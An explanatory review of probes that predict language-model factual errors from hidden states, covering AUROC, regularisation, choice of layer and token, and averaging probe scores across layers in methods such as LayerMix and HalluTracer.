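# Combining activations across layers and tokens to detect language-model errors

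## What does an error probe read inside a language model?

A large language model can state something false as fluently as something true. Many papers call this a hallucination. A plainer word is error, meaning an answer that some grading procedure has labelled wrong. An error probe is a small classifier that predicts such errors from the numbers the model computes while it reads a question or writes an answer. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples without changing the language model.

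The usual probe takes its input from one layer of the model at one token of the text, a small part of what the model computes for each answer. A growing number of methods use several layers, many tokens, or several answers to the same question. The extra input may contain more evidence of an error, but it also gives the probe more ways to fit chance patterns in its training examples. It is hard to predict which effect will be larger.

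### From a question to hidden states

Suppose someone asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model answers "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) divides the rest of the computation into three phases. An embedding turns each token into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Finally, an unembedding converts the last layer's vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

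A layer does not replace the vector it receives; it adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. The hidden state of a token after layer ℓ is the value of that total at that point:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

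The feed-forward update works on each token's vector separately, while attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The hidden state at the question mark can therefore contain information about "capital" and "Australia". The model computes this state before it chooses "Sydney", but the state may already favor that answer, since the last layer's state at that position determines the probability of "Sydney".

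The hidden state after layer 17 is the state after layer 16 plus one more update, so neighbouring layers hold mostly the same information. The state at a late token may also contain information that attention has copied from earlier tokens. Adding a second layer or token therefore partly repeats the first measurement, and the gain depends on how much of the added information is new.

The quantities involved are large. A model of about seven billion parameters typically has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 dimensions. For a 20-token answer, a probe could read any of the following:

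| Material | Numbers per answer |
|---|---|
| One layer, one token | 4,096 |
| One layer, 20 tokens | 81,920 |
| 32 layers, one token | 131,072 |
| 32 layers, 20 tokens | 2,621,440 |

The bottom row is the activation tensor, which contains all hidden states of an answer, arranged by layer, token and dimension. At two bytes per number it takes 5 MiB, and ten thousand training answers take about 52 GB. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, add that learning from the whole tensor takes many more labelled examples, that the number of tokens varies with the answer, and that the numbers of layers and dimensions vary with the language model. A compressed tensor can still be large. *ActMap* (2026) reports that one existing detector compresses every answer to 8 layers by 100 tokens, and a single input still takes 6.25 MiB.

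### The linear probe

The simplest probe reads one hidden state h and computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of 4,096 weights, one for each dimension, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each dimension by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) uses this probe as its baseline and counts d + 1 trainable parameters for a hidden state of d dimensions, or 4,097 in this example. The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along it a given state lies.

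Logistic regression finds w and b from labelled examples. With y = 1 for a wrong answer and y = 0 for a right one, it minimises the sum over all training examples of

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

If the answer is wrong, the example adds about 0.1 to the total loss when the probe gives p = 0.9, and 4.6 when it gives p = 0.01. Confident mistakes therefore dominate the total, and training adjusts the weights to remove them.

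The best-known early error probe was a small nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers, which Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained on the hidden state of a statement's final token in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They built a dataset of 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy reached 71% with layer 20 of OPT-6.7b and 83% with layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, compared with 50% for guessing. Later work has often found that a linear probe does as well, though this is still disputed.

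### Scoring a probe with AUROC

Most papers score probes by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose a probe gives three wrong answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right answers the scores 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a tie as half a pair in its definition of AUROC.

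AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so nobody has to choose a cut-off above which an answer counts as wrong. A poorly chosen cut-off can hide how well a classifier ranks answers. Azaria and Mitchell tested their layer-28 classifier on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. Its AUROC was 0.76, but its accuracy was only 64% with the cut-off at 0.5, because it rated too many sentences as true. When they set the cut-off using a held-out 30% of the sentences, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

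A detector can get a high AUROC by separating hard questions from easy ones, even if it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Sharma and colleagues therefore also report a within-question AUROC, which compares only answers to the same question. A detector that gives every answer to a question the same score gets exactly 0.5 on this measure, however high its ordinary AUROC is.

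### Overfitting and regularisation

A classifier overfits when it fits accidents of its training examples that do not recur in new ones. Its training score then overstates how well it will do on new data. Linear probes are simple, but they can easily overfit because their input has many dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and no more than 4,097 training examples, some choice of weights will almost always separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, even if the labels are random. Many studies have fewer examples than dimensions. For example, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used 444 programming tasks and hidden states of 2,560 dimensions.

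Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels to test whether their classifier could simply memorise its training data. Its accuracy on that data fell from 86.4% to 62.5%, so they concluded that it could not memorise everything. That seems right, although the excess over 50% on shuffled labels is all memorisation.

The standard remedy is L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the sum that training minimises, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A dimension then gets a large weight only if that weight lowers the loss on the training examples by more than it raises the penalty, so weak and accidental patterns get weights near zero. Many papers report the strength as C, which is the inverse of λ, so a small C means a strong penalty.

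The choice of regularisation strength matters more than its place in the methods sections suggests. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared C = 1.0 with C = 0.001 for a logistic probe on the oracle layer, the layer that looks best in the evaluation results. The stronger penalty (C = 0.001) raised average AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957, and from 0.889 to 0.921 for a last-layer probe. Someone comparing a poorly regularised one-layer probe with a carefully tuned multi-layer method could easily mistake a gain of that size for a benefit of the extra layers.

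Researchers guard against overfitting by dividing the data. They fit w and b on the training set, use the validation set to make choices such as the layer and the value of C, and use the test set once, for the final score. For the trivia dataset TriviaQA, Mrykhin and Malykh used 10,000 training, 1,000 validation and 17,944 test examples. Di Cicco had only 444 tasks, too few to set aside a fixed validation set, so he chose the layer and C by cross-validation inside each training portion, training on most of it and scoring on the rest in rotation. He repeated the whole procedure over 50 random splits. If a dataset has several answers per question, they all have to stay on the same side of the split so that the probe isn't trained on questions from the test set.

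Even a clean train-test split exposes only some of the accidental patterns a probe can exploit. If wrong answers in one dataset happen to be longer, they will be longer in its test set too, and a probe that has learned to detect length will score well there. Testing out of distribution, on a dataset the probe did not train on, can expose this. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained a conventional right-or-wrong probe on TriviaQA answers by the small model Gemma-2-2b-it. It scored 0.769 on new TriviaQA questions, 0.654 on a second question set, HaluEval, and 0.541 on a third, PopQA, which contains questions about obscure entities. The PopQA result may be partly due to the labels, because the models often requested clarification instead of answering, and the automatic grading marked those replies as errors.

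### Three tasks that papers mix

Papers on "hallucination detection" cover at least three different tasks.

In one setting, the model reads a statement supplied by a dataset, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and the probe judges whether it is true. When the dataset provides both right and wrong versions, this is the paired-example setting. Lee and colleagues chose it so that differences in how models write would not affect the measurement. Azaria and Mitchell's main dataset also consists of supplied statements. They made most of the false ones by taking a value from the wrong row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

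In another task, called the generated-answer setting, the probe judges an answer that the model has written itself. The model produces "Sydney", a grader labels it by comparing it with a reference answer, and the probe reads a hidden state at or near the end of the answer. This setting is closer to what a deployed detector would face, but the grader's mistakes produce wrong labels.

The remaining task is to predict an error before the answer begins. The labels again come from the model's own answers, but the probe reads the last token of the prompt. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found that a direction learned from trivia questions also predicted success on questions about cities and birth years, but failed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Di Cicco predicted whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests and reached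 an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and the probe still scored 0.842 after he removed the linear effect of length from every dimension of the activations.

A paper can include more than one of these tasks. In three of *HalluTracer*'s four benchmarks, the prompt contains a statement and the task is to judge whether it is true. The fourth, TruthfulQA, concerns errors in an answer the model has not yet written.

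Results are likely to differ between the tasks. Before the answer begins, a probe can detect that a question is difficult or unfamiliar, but if the model sometimes answers "Sydney" and sometimes "Canberra", the probe cannot tell which one it will give. Supplied errors also differ from a model's own. A model would hardly ever write that hydrogen has atomic number 34, so a probe might catch that error just by detecting improbable text. This would not help with "Sydney", which the model gives because it assigns it a high probability.

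The evidence on this is limited but points the same way. In a pilot with one model and 817 TruthfulQA examples, Lee and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.943 with their full probe on paired examples. When they applied the direction between the average right and average wrong hidden state to answers the model had generated, the AUROC was 0.477, which is no better than guessing. That direction alone is weaker than the full probe even on paired examples (0.834 on average in their main experiments), but this difference is far too small to explain the drop. The pilot does not show that generated errors are undetectable, because training a probe on generated answers could yield a different direction. Azaria and Mitchell had earlier found a smaller drop with OPT-6.7b. Layer 20 gave their best accuracy on supplied statements, at 71%, but only 60% on the model's own sentences, where layer 28 did best.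 They had no good explanation for why the best layer changed.

### What there is to combine

Azaria and Mitchell proposed combining several layers and using the hidden states of all the words in a statement. Later methods have done both, and they can be grouped by what they combine: layers, tokens, both layers and tokens, or sampled answers.

Combining layers means reading the same token at several depths. One can train a probe for each layer and average the outputs, or train one classifier on all the layers jointly, as *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) does across the entire residual stream. Either approach avoids relying on a single layer when the best layer differs between models and datasets. Combining tokens can help because an error may be confined to a few words, such as a name or a date, whose position varies from answer to answer. A probe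 that combines both layers and tokens reads the activation tensor, whole or compressed, so the difficulties of size described above apply.

A detector can also sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree, either in wording and meaning or, as EigenScore does, in their hidden states. Such a score may need no labelled errors, but it takes more computation because the model must generate every additional answer. Hidden states from other layers and tokens are by-products of an answer the model has already written. Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, found that a simple probe on a single long answer performed about as well as methods that draw many samples, with up to 100 times less computation.

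## How well does one well-chosen layer and token do?

A method that combines several layers or tokens should beat the best probe trained on a single hidden state. A single-state probe's performance depends on its layer and token, and papers choose both in very different ways. A poor choice can lower the probe's AUROC by more than 0.2, which is enough to make a mediocre combination method look like an improvement.

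### How AUROC changes with depth

Probes on the first few layers do poorly. AUROC then rises until about the middle of the network and changes little after that, sometimes falling slightly near the end. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found roughly this shape at the last prompt token in six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial question answering, a probe that averages over the answer tokens follows a similar curve, with AUROC rising from 0.67–0.70 at the embedding to 0.76–0.79 at about two-thirds of the depth and staying there.

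A plateau is expected because evidence of an error that appears in the residual stream at layer 14 is usually still there at layer 20. Di Cicco suggests that the decline at the end occurs because the last layers replace general information about the text with information for predicting the next token.

AUROC can vary little across the middle and later layers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) covers three models and three concepts, including truthfulness and sentiment. From three-eighths of the depth upward, AUROC varies by at most 0.04 between layers. The layer the study used throughout was never more than 0.006 below the best one, and their 95% intervals always overlapped.

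The position of the best layer varies a great deal. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports best layers for nine models solving mathematics problems, ranging from layer 8 of 32 in Phi-3.5-mini to layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mrykhin and Malykh compared three sizes of Qwen3 on three datasets. Near the end of the answer, the median best layer was 19 of 28 in the smallest model, 25 of 36 in the middle one and 57 of 64 in the largest. Earlier work cited in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) also found that the best layer is deeper in larger models. Mrykhin and Malykh propose counting from the end of the network, because the median best layer was 7 to 11 layers from the end in all three models. That distance looks less stable across datasets, with the median ranging from 3 layers on medical questions to 15 on trivia.

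Some of this variation in the best layer is probably noise. When layers perform about equally well, a few test questions can decide which one scores highest. *Hidden Error Awareness* trained its probes on only 100 problems, so its range of 25% to 96% of the depth may reflect the sample more than differences between the models.

### Ways of choosing a layer

The simplest rule is to use the last layer. This requires no data, but it usually lowers performance. In the paired-example setting, Lee and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.918 for the last layer, 0.941 for the middle layer and 0.952 for the oracle layer. A fixed depth past the middle is a better default. *Confidently Wrong* fixed its probe at two-thirds of the depth in advance. This was the best layer for two of its three models, and for Llama-3.1-8B it scored 0.013 lower than layer 16.

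A validation sweep trains one probe per layer and keeps the layer that does best on validation data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions only for this step. They scored every second layer of the small models and every fourth layer of the large ones by three-fold cross-validation, then used the chosen layer on all the other datasets. Bhandari and colleagues were slightly less strict. They picked the layer with the highest validation AUROC, but considered only layers whose results on the TriviaQA test set were statistically significant, which let test data influence the choice. This condition is so weak that it is unlikely to have mattered much.

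Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used a Bayesian search to avoid training a probe on every layer. The search starts with probes at three random layers and fits a smooth curve, with uncertainty, to the results. In each of five further steps, it tries the layer with the largest expected improvement. It settled on layer 22 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 29 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers, but if the count includes the embedding, layer 29 is the last one. Training eight probes instead of about 30 helps when each probe takes a long time to train, but for small probes on stored hidden states, a full sweep takes well under a minute.

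Other shortcuts rank layers by some property of their hidden states. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) selected "critical" layers by how far the average hidden states of the two classes differ in direction. Replacing these layers with a randomly drawn set gave equal or better precision, recall and F1 (a combination of precision and recall) at every stage of the method. The comparison used only one random draw and one model, but a plateau in performance across layers would produce this result.

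### Nested cross-validation and the code-correctness study

Di Cicco chose his layer by nested cross-validation, which repeats the choice within each training set. For each of 50 random splits, he used five-fold cross-validation on 80% of the programming tasks to compare 40 settings, one for each combination of eight layers and five regularisation strengths. He then retrained the best setting on all of that 80% and scored it once on the held-out 20%.

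The average test AUROC of 0.881 therefore describes a procedure, including its choice of layer, and does not belong to any particular layer. In fact the choice kept changing:

| Layer | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times chosen | 13 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Layer 30 won most often, but in fewer than a third of the splits, because the layers performed almost equally well. In a separate sweep, the cross-validated AUROC of all eight layers lay between 0.873 and 0.878, and Di Cicco calls layer 30 and its neighbours statistically indistinguishable. By a standard approximation, the AUROC from a single test portion of 89 tasks has a standard error of about 0.035, seven times the spread between the layers. Comparing layers on the same tasks cancels part of that error, but one split could still easily make the wrong layer look best.

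Layer 29 does almost as well as layer 30. Di Cicco recorded only layers 29 to 36 of a 36-layer model, so this result doesn't show that the layer never matters. The two layers chosen most often were at the shallow end of that range, so a somewhat earlier layer might have done better.

### FEPoID

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the layer without labels, using a criterion called the first effective peak of intrinsic dimension (FEPoID). The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to describe where they lie. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of about two, although it sits in three-dimensional space.

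FEPoID starts by collecting the hidden states of many answers at one reading position, separately for each layer. For every hidden state, it finds the distance r₁ to the nearest other hidden state from that layer and the distance r₂ to the second nearest, and computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. In a space of D dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as r^D. The second neighbour is therefore only slightly farther away than the first when D is large. More exactly, the share of points whose ratio exceeds a value x should be

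P(μ > x) = x^(−D)

In 10 dimensions, about 39% of the points would have a ratio above 1.1, compared with 15% in 20 dimensions. Taking logarithms gives −log P(μ > x) = D log x, so D is the slope of a straight line fitted to the observed ratios.

This gives one estimate of D per layer. In the curves that Wang and colleagues plotted, D typically peaks in the middle layers and often reaches a second, higher peak near the output. They suggest that the earlier peak reflects abstract meaning and the later one reflects the surface details needed to predict the next token. Taking the highest value would often select a late layer, so FEPoID takes the first peak that is not followed by a steady rise to a higher value within w layers, usually seven.

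Suppose the estimates for eleven layers are 10, 14, 13, 15, 17, 20, 18, 16, 19, 25 and 22, and w is 3. Layer 2 is a peak, but the next three values (13, 15, 17) rise steadily and pass 14, so the rule discards it. Layer 6 is also a peak, and the next three values (18, 16, 19) do not rise steadily, so FEPoID selects it, even though layer 10 has the highest value.

Wang and colleagues then trained a small neural network on the selected layer. They tested the method on five question-answering datasets and two summarisation datasets, and compared it with six other criteria for choosing a layer. The table gives average AUROC for three of the seven criteria, using the hidden state at the last answer token. One of the three is an ordinary sweep that keeps the layer with the lowest validation loss.

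| Criterion | Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Questions, Mistral-7B | Summaries, Llama-3.1-8B | Summaries, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| FEPoID | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |

On questions, FEPoID does about as well as the sweep. Their averages for Llama differ by 0.0003, although FEPoID scores 0.035 lower on TriviaQA. On a model with one billion parameters, FEPoID scored slightly lower, at 0.706 against 0.711. Its advantage on summaries is larger, especially for Mistral. But the sweep in this comparison chooses the layer with the lowest loss, whereas most other studies choose the layer by validation AUROC, the metric they report. A layer whose probe is overconfident can have a high loss and still rank answers well, so a sweep by AUROC might close some of the gap.

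FEPoID also saves little time, taking about 10 seconds for all 32 layers compared with about 30 for the validation sweep. The probe needs labelled answers for training anyway, so choosing the layer without labels helps mainly when there are too few to set some aside for validation.

Wang and colleagues also trained linear probes on the selected layer and its three neighbours on either side. On TriviaQA, all seven layers scored between 0.847 and 0.856, another plateau. On the PsiLoQA dataset, the selected layer scored 0.885, the next one 0.792 and the one after that 0.856. One layer is unlikely to remove so much information and the next to restore it, so the dip more likely comes from how that probe was fitted. Uneven scores across layers may therefore not reflect real differences in the information the layers contain.

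### Choosing the token

The last prompt token and the last answer token are the easiest positions to find. Only the last prompt token allows a warning before the answer starts, but a probe there gives every possible answer to a question the same score. The hidden state at the last answer token can draw on the whole answer through attention, but it may not retain the relevant information. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a probe on the final period of "Boston is in the US." relies on the model to carry the evidence that far, even though the claim is settled a few words earlier.

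Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had already measured how much this matters. They let four models answer freely on ten datasets and trained linear probes at several token positions, choosing the layer for each position on validation data. One position was the exact answer, defined as the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", it is "Hartford". The table shows AUROC for the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b on trivia and mathematics.

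| Reading position | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Math | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last answer token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

For Mistral on TriviaQA, errors were harder to detect from activations at the end of the answer than from those before the answer began. Across all positions, the signal is strong right after the prompt, weakens as the model writes, peaks at the exact answer and partly recovers at the end. The exact answer does not always have a clear advantage. With the base version of Mistral-7b, it scored only 0.84 against 0.83 on TriviaQA, and the last answer token was ahead by 0.01 on a dataset of questions about film roles.

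The harder problem is finding the exact answer. When the possible answers formed a small set, Orgad and colleagues found it with simple rules. For open questions, they searched the text for the reference answer. If it was absent, they asked Mistral-7b-Instruct to copy out the relevant words, and dropped the question if five attempts failed. Wang and colleagues call the method impractical because a deployed detector has no reference answer to search for. That seems too strong, since models can usually extract the exact answer from their own output. They succeeded in 95% to 99% of cases when Orgad and colleagues tested this on 1,000 TriviaQA answers, though it requires an extra model call for each answer. Another possible problem is that the main procedure located most right answers by string search and most wrong ones with a language model. If the two methods tend to stop at slightly different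 tokens, the probe could learn that difference.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) later adopted exact answer tokens for its analysis and added exact question tokens, such as the subject and the property being asked about. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) finds the strongest signal at the first token of a hallucinated passage, while Orgad and colleagues got better results from the last token of the exact answer than from the first. These findings are compatible because the tasks differ. A detector that flags individual tokens can detect where the text goes wrong, while a probe that judges a whole answer benefits from having the complete answer, such as a full name.

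Wang and colleagues propose using the last token of the first sentence instead. A short program finds it by scanning the answer for the first period that isn't part of a decimal number, an abbreviation, an initial or an ellipsis, so no reference answer or second model is needed. With the layer selected by FEPoID, average AUROC on the question-answering datasets rose from 0.725 to 0.875 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.853 to 0.869 for Mistral-7B.

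The two models differ because of how they end their answers. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence. Llama often kept writing until the 30-token limit, repeating itself, drifting to another subject or contradicting what it had said. Asked where in Missouri a radio station is, it answered "The Ozark Mountains" and then restated this until it reached the limit. In such cases, the last answer token was an arbitrary word in an unfinished sentence. Later tokens don't affect the hidden state at the end of the first sentence, so stopping the model there would have worked equally well.

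Keeping only the first sentence of a response works when the answer comes first. These prompts asked for brief answers, and most of the models gave them at the start of their output. The first sentence of a step-by-step solution usually just sets up the problem, so stopping there would discard useful evidence. *DRIFT* (2026) tested a detector on growing portions of multi-step answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. AUROC rose by 0.049 as the portion grew from 5% to 100%. The detector was trained only on complete answers, so part of that gain may arise because short fragments differ from its training data.

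### Baselines that are too weak or too strong

Suppose a new method combines all layers and reaches an average AUROC of 0.945 in Lee and colleagues' setting. It beats their last-layer probe by 0.027, but it beats a middle-layer probe, which needs no more compute, by only 0.004, and it falls 0.007 short of a probe on the oracle layer. The last-layer comparison overstates the benefit of combining layers, because moving the single probe to the middle layer would achieve 0.023 of the 0.027 gain.

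The oracle layer's score, by contrast, tends to be too high, because it is the highest of many noisy measurements. If 32 layers all had a true AUROC of 0.80, a test set of 100 wrong and 100 right answers would measure each with a standard error of about 0.03. If the errors were independent, the best layer would appear to score about 0.86 on average. With 5,000 answers of each kind, its score would be only about 0.01 too high. Real layers are tested on the same questions and share much of the same information, which makes the inflation smaller. *Do Probing and Steering* checked for this inflation by choosing the best setting on one held-out split and reporting its score on another, and its conclusions hardly changed.

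An oracle can also choose a different layer for every test set, which no deployed detector can do. This advantage remains however large the test sets are, and it should matter most on new kinds of questions. An aggregate that only matches the oracle may therefore still be better than any single layer chosen in advance. Papers do not always make clear which kind of baseline they report. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) gives results for the "best block", defined as the layer with the highest AUROC averaged over three random seeds. That appears to be an oracle layer, since averaging over seeds reduces the effect of luck but still uses the same results to choose the layer and to evaluate it.

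A fair single-layer baseline uses a layer chosen on validation data, a sensible token position, and the same training examples and equally careful regularisation as the aggregate. With answers truncated to the first sentence, FEPoID and the validation sweep differed by only 0.0004 for Llama and 0.002 for Mistral, whereas truncation itself had raised Llama's score by 0.15. A method that pools all the tokens of an untruncated answer could therefore seem far better than a last-token probe simply because it includes the first sentence.

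## Does averaging probe scores across layers help, and do learned weights add more?

Score averaging trains one probe per layer and averages their outputs. It is the simplest way to use several layers because each probe still has to fit only one layer's dimensions. Two papers from 2026 compare it with single layers in detail. Both find a gain, tiny in one and large in the other, but their results differ on whether to average every layer or only those whose probes perform well.

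### LayerMix

Lee and colleagues call their version LayerMix. It has three stages:

1. Score every layer by five-fold cross-validation on the training data, using a logistic probe with a strong penalty (C = 0.001). A layer's score is its mean AUROC over the folds.
2. Keep the K layers with the highest scores. The default is K = 5.
3. Retrain a probe on each of these layers with all the training data, and average the five probabilities with equal weights.

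The layers LayerMix chooses are usually neighbours. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, where layer 18 was best, it chose layers 17 to 21, and each scored above 0.93 in cross-validation. Scoring all the layers took about 30 seconds for 5,000 examples, and training the final five probes took about another five seconds.

The main comparison covers Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets in the paired-example setting. Every probe reads the last token of the supplied text. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models.

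| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Oracle layer | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| Average of all layers | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| LayerMix | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |

(The last-layer mean is the published figure; the three datasets imply 0.916.)

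LayerMix beats the middle layer by 0.013, and the difference is significant in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Lee and colleagues estimate that a detector that catches 90% of the errors would therefore raise 15% to 20% fewer false alarms. But the oracle layer beats the middle layer by 0.011, so most of the improvement comes from using a better layer. LayerMix's margin over the oracle layer is only 0.002, though it is consistent. Six of the nine differences were significant after correction for multiple tests. Across 25 models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, LayerMix matched or beat the oracle layer in 72 of 75 cases, but it never gained more than 0.008.

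Lee and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to match the oracle without access to one. Choosing a single layer by cross-validation doesn't need an oracle either, so the most useful test would compare averaging with this simpler approach. Their ablation has a row for K = 1, but it is labelled as the oracle and has identical figures, so it probably isn't a separate test. A layer chosen by cross-validation is unlikely to beat the oracle, and it would score only slightly lower if neighbouring layers perform about equally well. Averaging itself therefore probably adds a few thousandths of AUROC.

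Which layers go into the average matters more than how many. Mean AUROC stayed between 0.952 and 0.954 when 3 to 10 layers were averaged. But when Lee and colleagues picked the five layers with the largest standardised distance between the average hidden states for right and wrong outputs, the chosen layers were scattered, and their average scored 0.943, below the single best layer.

### HalluTracer

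HalluTracer, the method of Guo and colleagues, averages probe scores over all layers and reads a different kind of activation, the outputs of individual attention heads. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head produces a short vector (128 numbers in Llama-2-7B) before the layer merges these vectors into its attention update. Guo and colleagues train a logistic probe on every head at the last prompt token, and in each layer they keep the head whose probe has the highest training AUROC. They repeat this on three random resamples of the training data and average the resulting logits. A logit is the sum w·h + b before the sigmoid turns it into a probability, so a logit of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The final score is the unweighted mean of these logits over all layers.

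They compared this mean with the single layer that best separated true from false statements in the training data. The comparison covered 18 conditions, pairing each of six models (7 to 32 billion parameters) with each of three datasets, including Azaria and Mitchell's TrueFalse. The mean had a higher AUROC in all 18 conditions, by 0.55 to 5.15 points, where a point is 0.01.

| Dataset | One selected layer | Mean of all layers | Gain across the six models |
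|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval2 | 0.813 | 0.831 | 1.22 to 2.24 points |
| TrueFalse | 0.967 | 0.975 | 0.55 to 1.03 points |
| HELM | 0.844 | 0.885 | 3.16 to 5.15 points |

The average gain, 2.2 points, is about ten times LayerMix's margin over the oracle layer. Some of that difference comes from a weaker single-layer baseline. Guo and colleagues chose the layer on training data, apparently the same examples used to train the probes, which favours layers whose probes overfit. With Qwen2.5-7B on HELM, the five folds selected five different layers. But unstable selection can't be the whole explanation, because with Llama-3.1-8B on HELM, all five folds selected the same layer and the mean still gained 3.16 points.

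A more serious difference is that "one layer" here means one attention head. An ordinary probe reads the residual stream, which has thousands of dimensions and includes what every earlier head has added. In a control with five of the models, Guo and colleagues trained one probe per layer on the full residual stream and averaged the logits as before. AUROC changed by at most half a point on HaluEval2 and TrueFalse and rose by a further 1.8 to 2.3 points on HELM. They gave no single-layer result for the residual stream, so we don't know how much of the large HELM gain a probe on one layer's full hidden state would have achieved by itself.

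### Why averaging helps

Averaging layer scores helps for the same reason that repeating a measurement does, and it has the same limit. In a simple model, m layer scores are each scaled to have variance 1 among right answers and also among wrong ones. Every layer has the same gap D between its average scores for wrong and right answers, so D is each layer's signal-to-noise ratio. The scores of any two layers have correlation r within each class. A positive r means that when one layer's probe scores a right answer too high, the others tend to do so too.

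The mean of the m scores has the same gap D. Its variance is the sum of m variances of 1 and m(m−1) covariances of r, divided by m²:

[m + m(m−1)r] / m² = r + (1−r)/m

The signal-to-noise ratio of the mean is therefore

D / √(r + (1−r)/m)

If the scores are Gaussian, the AUROC is Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is because AUROC is the probability that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right answer, and the difference between their scores has mean D and variance 2.

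As an illustration, with invented values rather than measured ones, let D = 1.4 and r = 0.75:

| Layers averaged | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.55 | 1.58 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| AUROC | 0.839 | 0.855 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.872 | 0.874 |

Averaging probe scores across 32 layers raises AUROC from about 0.84 for a single layer to 0.87. Adding a second layer gives nearly half of that gain, and layers beyond the eighth add little. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged two, four or eight evenly spaced layers. AUROC was higher with eight layers than with two in all nine conditions, and using every layer did as well as using eight or somewhat better.

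The gain is limited because averaging cancels only the errors that layers don't share. If an unusual name in the question raises every layer's score, the mean rises by the same amount. With r = 0.95 instead of 0.75, averaging 32 layers would raise AUROC by only 0.006. Neighbouring residual-stream layers hold mostly the same information, so gains from a contiguous band like LayerMix's are likely to be small.

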